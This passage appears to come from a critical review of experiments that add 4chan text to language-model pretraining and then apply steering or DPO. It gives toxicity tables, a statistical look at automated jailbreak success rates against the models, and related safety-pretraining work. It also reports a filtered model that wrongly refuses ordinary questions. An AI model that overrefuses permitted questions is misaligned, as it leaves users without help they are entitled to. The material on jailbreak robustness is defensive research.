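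ToxiGen may be an easier test for the steered models because the main probes were trained on ToxiGen texts. If the steering directions came from those probes, the ToxiGen scores measure how well steering works on the kind of text used to define the directions, and RealToxicityPrompts would be the better guide to toxicity in general. Posts from a political board may also resemble ToxiGen's hostile statements about groups more than they resemble the web sentences in RealToxicityPrompts.

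Perspective tends to give high scores to harmless text about identity groups, which could also affect the comparison. Steering that made a model avoid mentioning Jewish or gay people would lower its score without making it fairer. The team doesn't report human ratings of the steered text or test how well the steered models answer harmless questions about each group, either of which would help detect this.

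### After fine-tuning

Most developers rely on further training rather than steering, so the team also tested both supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table gives the toxicity scores and the loss.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuned: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss | DPO: ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
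|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models trained with 4chan text were at most about two points less toxic than the clean model and had a slightly higher loss, which is little evidence of a benefit. The DPO results are the best evidence for the team's claim. The model trained with 5% 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model on both tests and had a lower loss. With 10%, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was less than half that of the clean model, and loss was only 0.02 higher. This advantage can't come from the choice of steering directions, because DPO doesn't use any.

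The table does not report variation between runs, so it is unclear how much the DPO results would change with other seeds. However, the pattern is consistent across the four shares, so an accident in one model is unlikely to explain it.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar reversal. Before post-training, the model with added documents about badly behaved AI made more misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, but after post-training it made fewer. Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked even better.

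### Resistance to attack

The team also tested whether models trained with 4chan text were harder to attack. They used an automated method that has access to a model's weights and searches for wording that makes the model comply with a harmful request. They attacked each model with 200 prompts and recorded how often it produced harmful text.

| 4chan share | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
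| 0% | 80% | 46% |
| 10% | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, the 4chan text gave no protection. With strong steering, the model with 4chan text did better by 7.5 points. If the two sets of outcomes are independent, the standard error of that difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{200} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2 to 17 points, which includes no difference at all.

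A paired analysis could be more precise if both models were tested on the same prompts. With steering, 92 attacks succeeded on the clean model and 77 on the model trained with 4chan text. This difference of 15 would be statistically significant if the models had different outcomes on no more than about 58 prompts. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about 98. The actual number can't be calculated from the published success rates. Even a paired test wouldn't account for differences between training runs, which were several points in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiments.

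The comparison has the same problem as the toxicity scores, because strong steering left the two models with different losses, 2.88 for the clean model and 3.23 for the model with 4chan text. The second model may have produced less harmful text partly because it was worse at producing any coherent text. A fairer test would attack the model with 4chan text under medium steering, where its loss is 2.85, but the team tested only strong steering.

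*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports a similar pattern with the same kind of attack. The study compared a model trained only on safe text with models that also trained on rewritten and tagged harmful text from some point in pretraining. With ordinary decoding, the attack succeeded about equally often against all the models. With SafeBeam, which uses the tags to steer output, the models that began training on this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted the attack much better than the safe-only model. Together, the two experiments suggest that learning about harmful text does little to stop such attacks unless that knowledge is used during generation.

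### From adding toxic text to filtering it

No other team appears to have repeated the whole experiment by pretraining on different shares of raw toxic text and then steering the models. The design differs too much from ordinary filtering to settle whether developers should filter toxic data, although the original team presents the result as a definitive answer.

The models also differed in how much training they received. The team kept the amount of C4 text constant, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as much as 25.7 billion, an increase of 28%. The model with 10% 4chan text had roughly a tenth more training than the clean one. The team equalised the totals for MMLU but not for the toxicity tests. A better control would have added the same amount of harmless forum text.

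The experiment's toxic text is also unusual in kind and amount. Ordinary filters remove abusive or sexual pages from across the web, along with many harmless pages they misclassify. The experiment adds posts from a single board with its own slang and recurring topics. The toxic share of C4 is about two percentage points lower than Common Crawl's, so adding 10% 4chan text is a much larger change than most filters make.

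*Safety Pretraining* tests removal more directly, by comparing 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different versions of its corpus. After safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model trained on the raw text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. This supports the idea that removing harmful text can make safety training less durable. However, the safest subset also leaves out other useful text, and the five-point difference could be due to chance if each corpus had only one run.

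The same experiment suggests that developers don't need to keep harmful text in its original form. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text reduced the rate to 33.6%. Adding refusal examples as well lowered it to 25.1%, and texts explaining why certain behaviour is harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

Rewriting worked less well than filtering in the artificial world of drugs that Li and colleagues created, where the harmful behaviour depended on specific facts. If *Deep Ignorance* is right to distinguish such knowledge from tendencies like toxicity, the 4chan result doesn't justify keeping text about biological weapons in the training data.

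The filtering method can also affect how easily developers can train a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their medical-filter models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, but the token-removal model didn't have this problem. Removing a subject therefore doesn't always make a model harder to control, but document filtering did here, even though the subject was medicine rather than toxicity.

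Adding toxic text may also have harmful effects that the 4chan experiment didn't measure, since the team ran no stereotype benchmark and didn't test performance on different dialects. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, removing toxic sentences reduced social bias, so adding posts from a board known for abuse could increase it. It is unknown whether steering or DPO would undo that increase.

Models may be able to recognise toxicity better without being trained to write toxic text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* tested this by letting a model read toxic sentences from Reddit without training it to predict them, so it learned only from the harmless sentences that followed. Probes recognised toxicity better in these models than in models trained on the same text in the usual way, and the models' output was much less toxic. The advantage remained after instruction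 tuning. The researchers applied the method only near the end of pretraining and left its effect on jailbreaks to future work.
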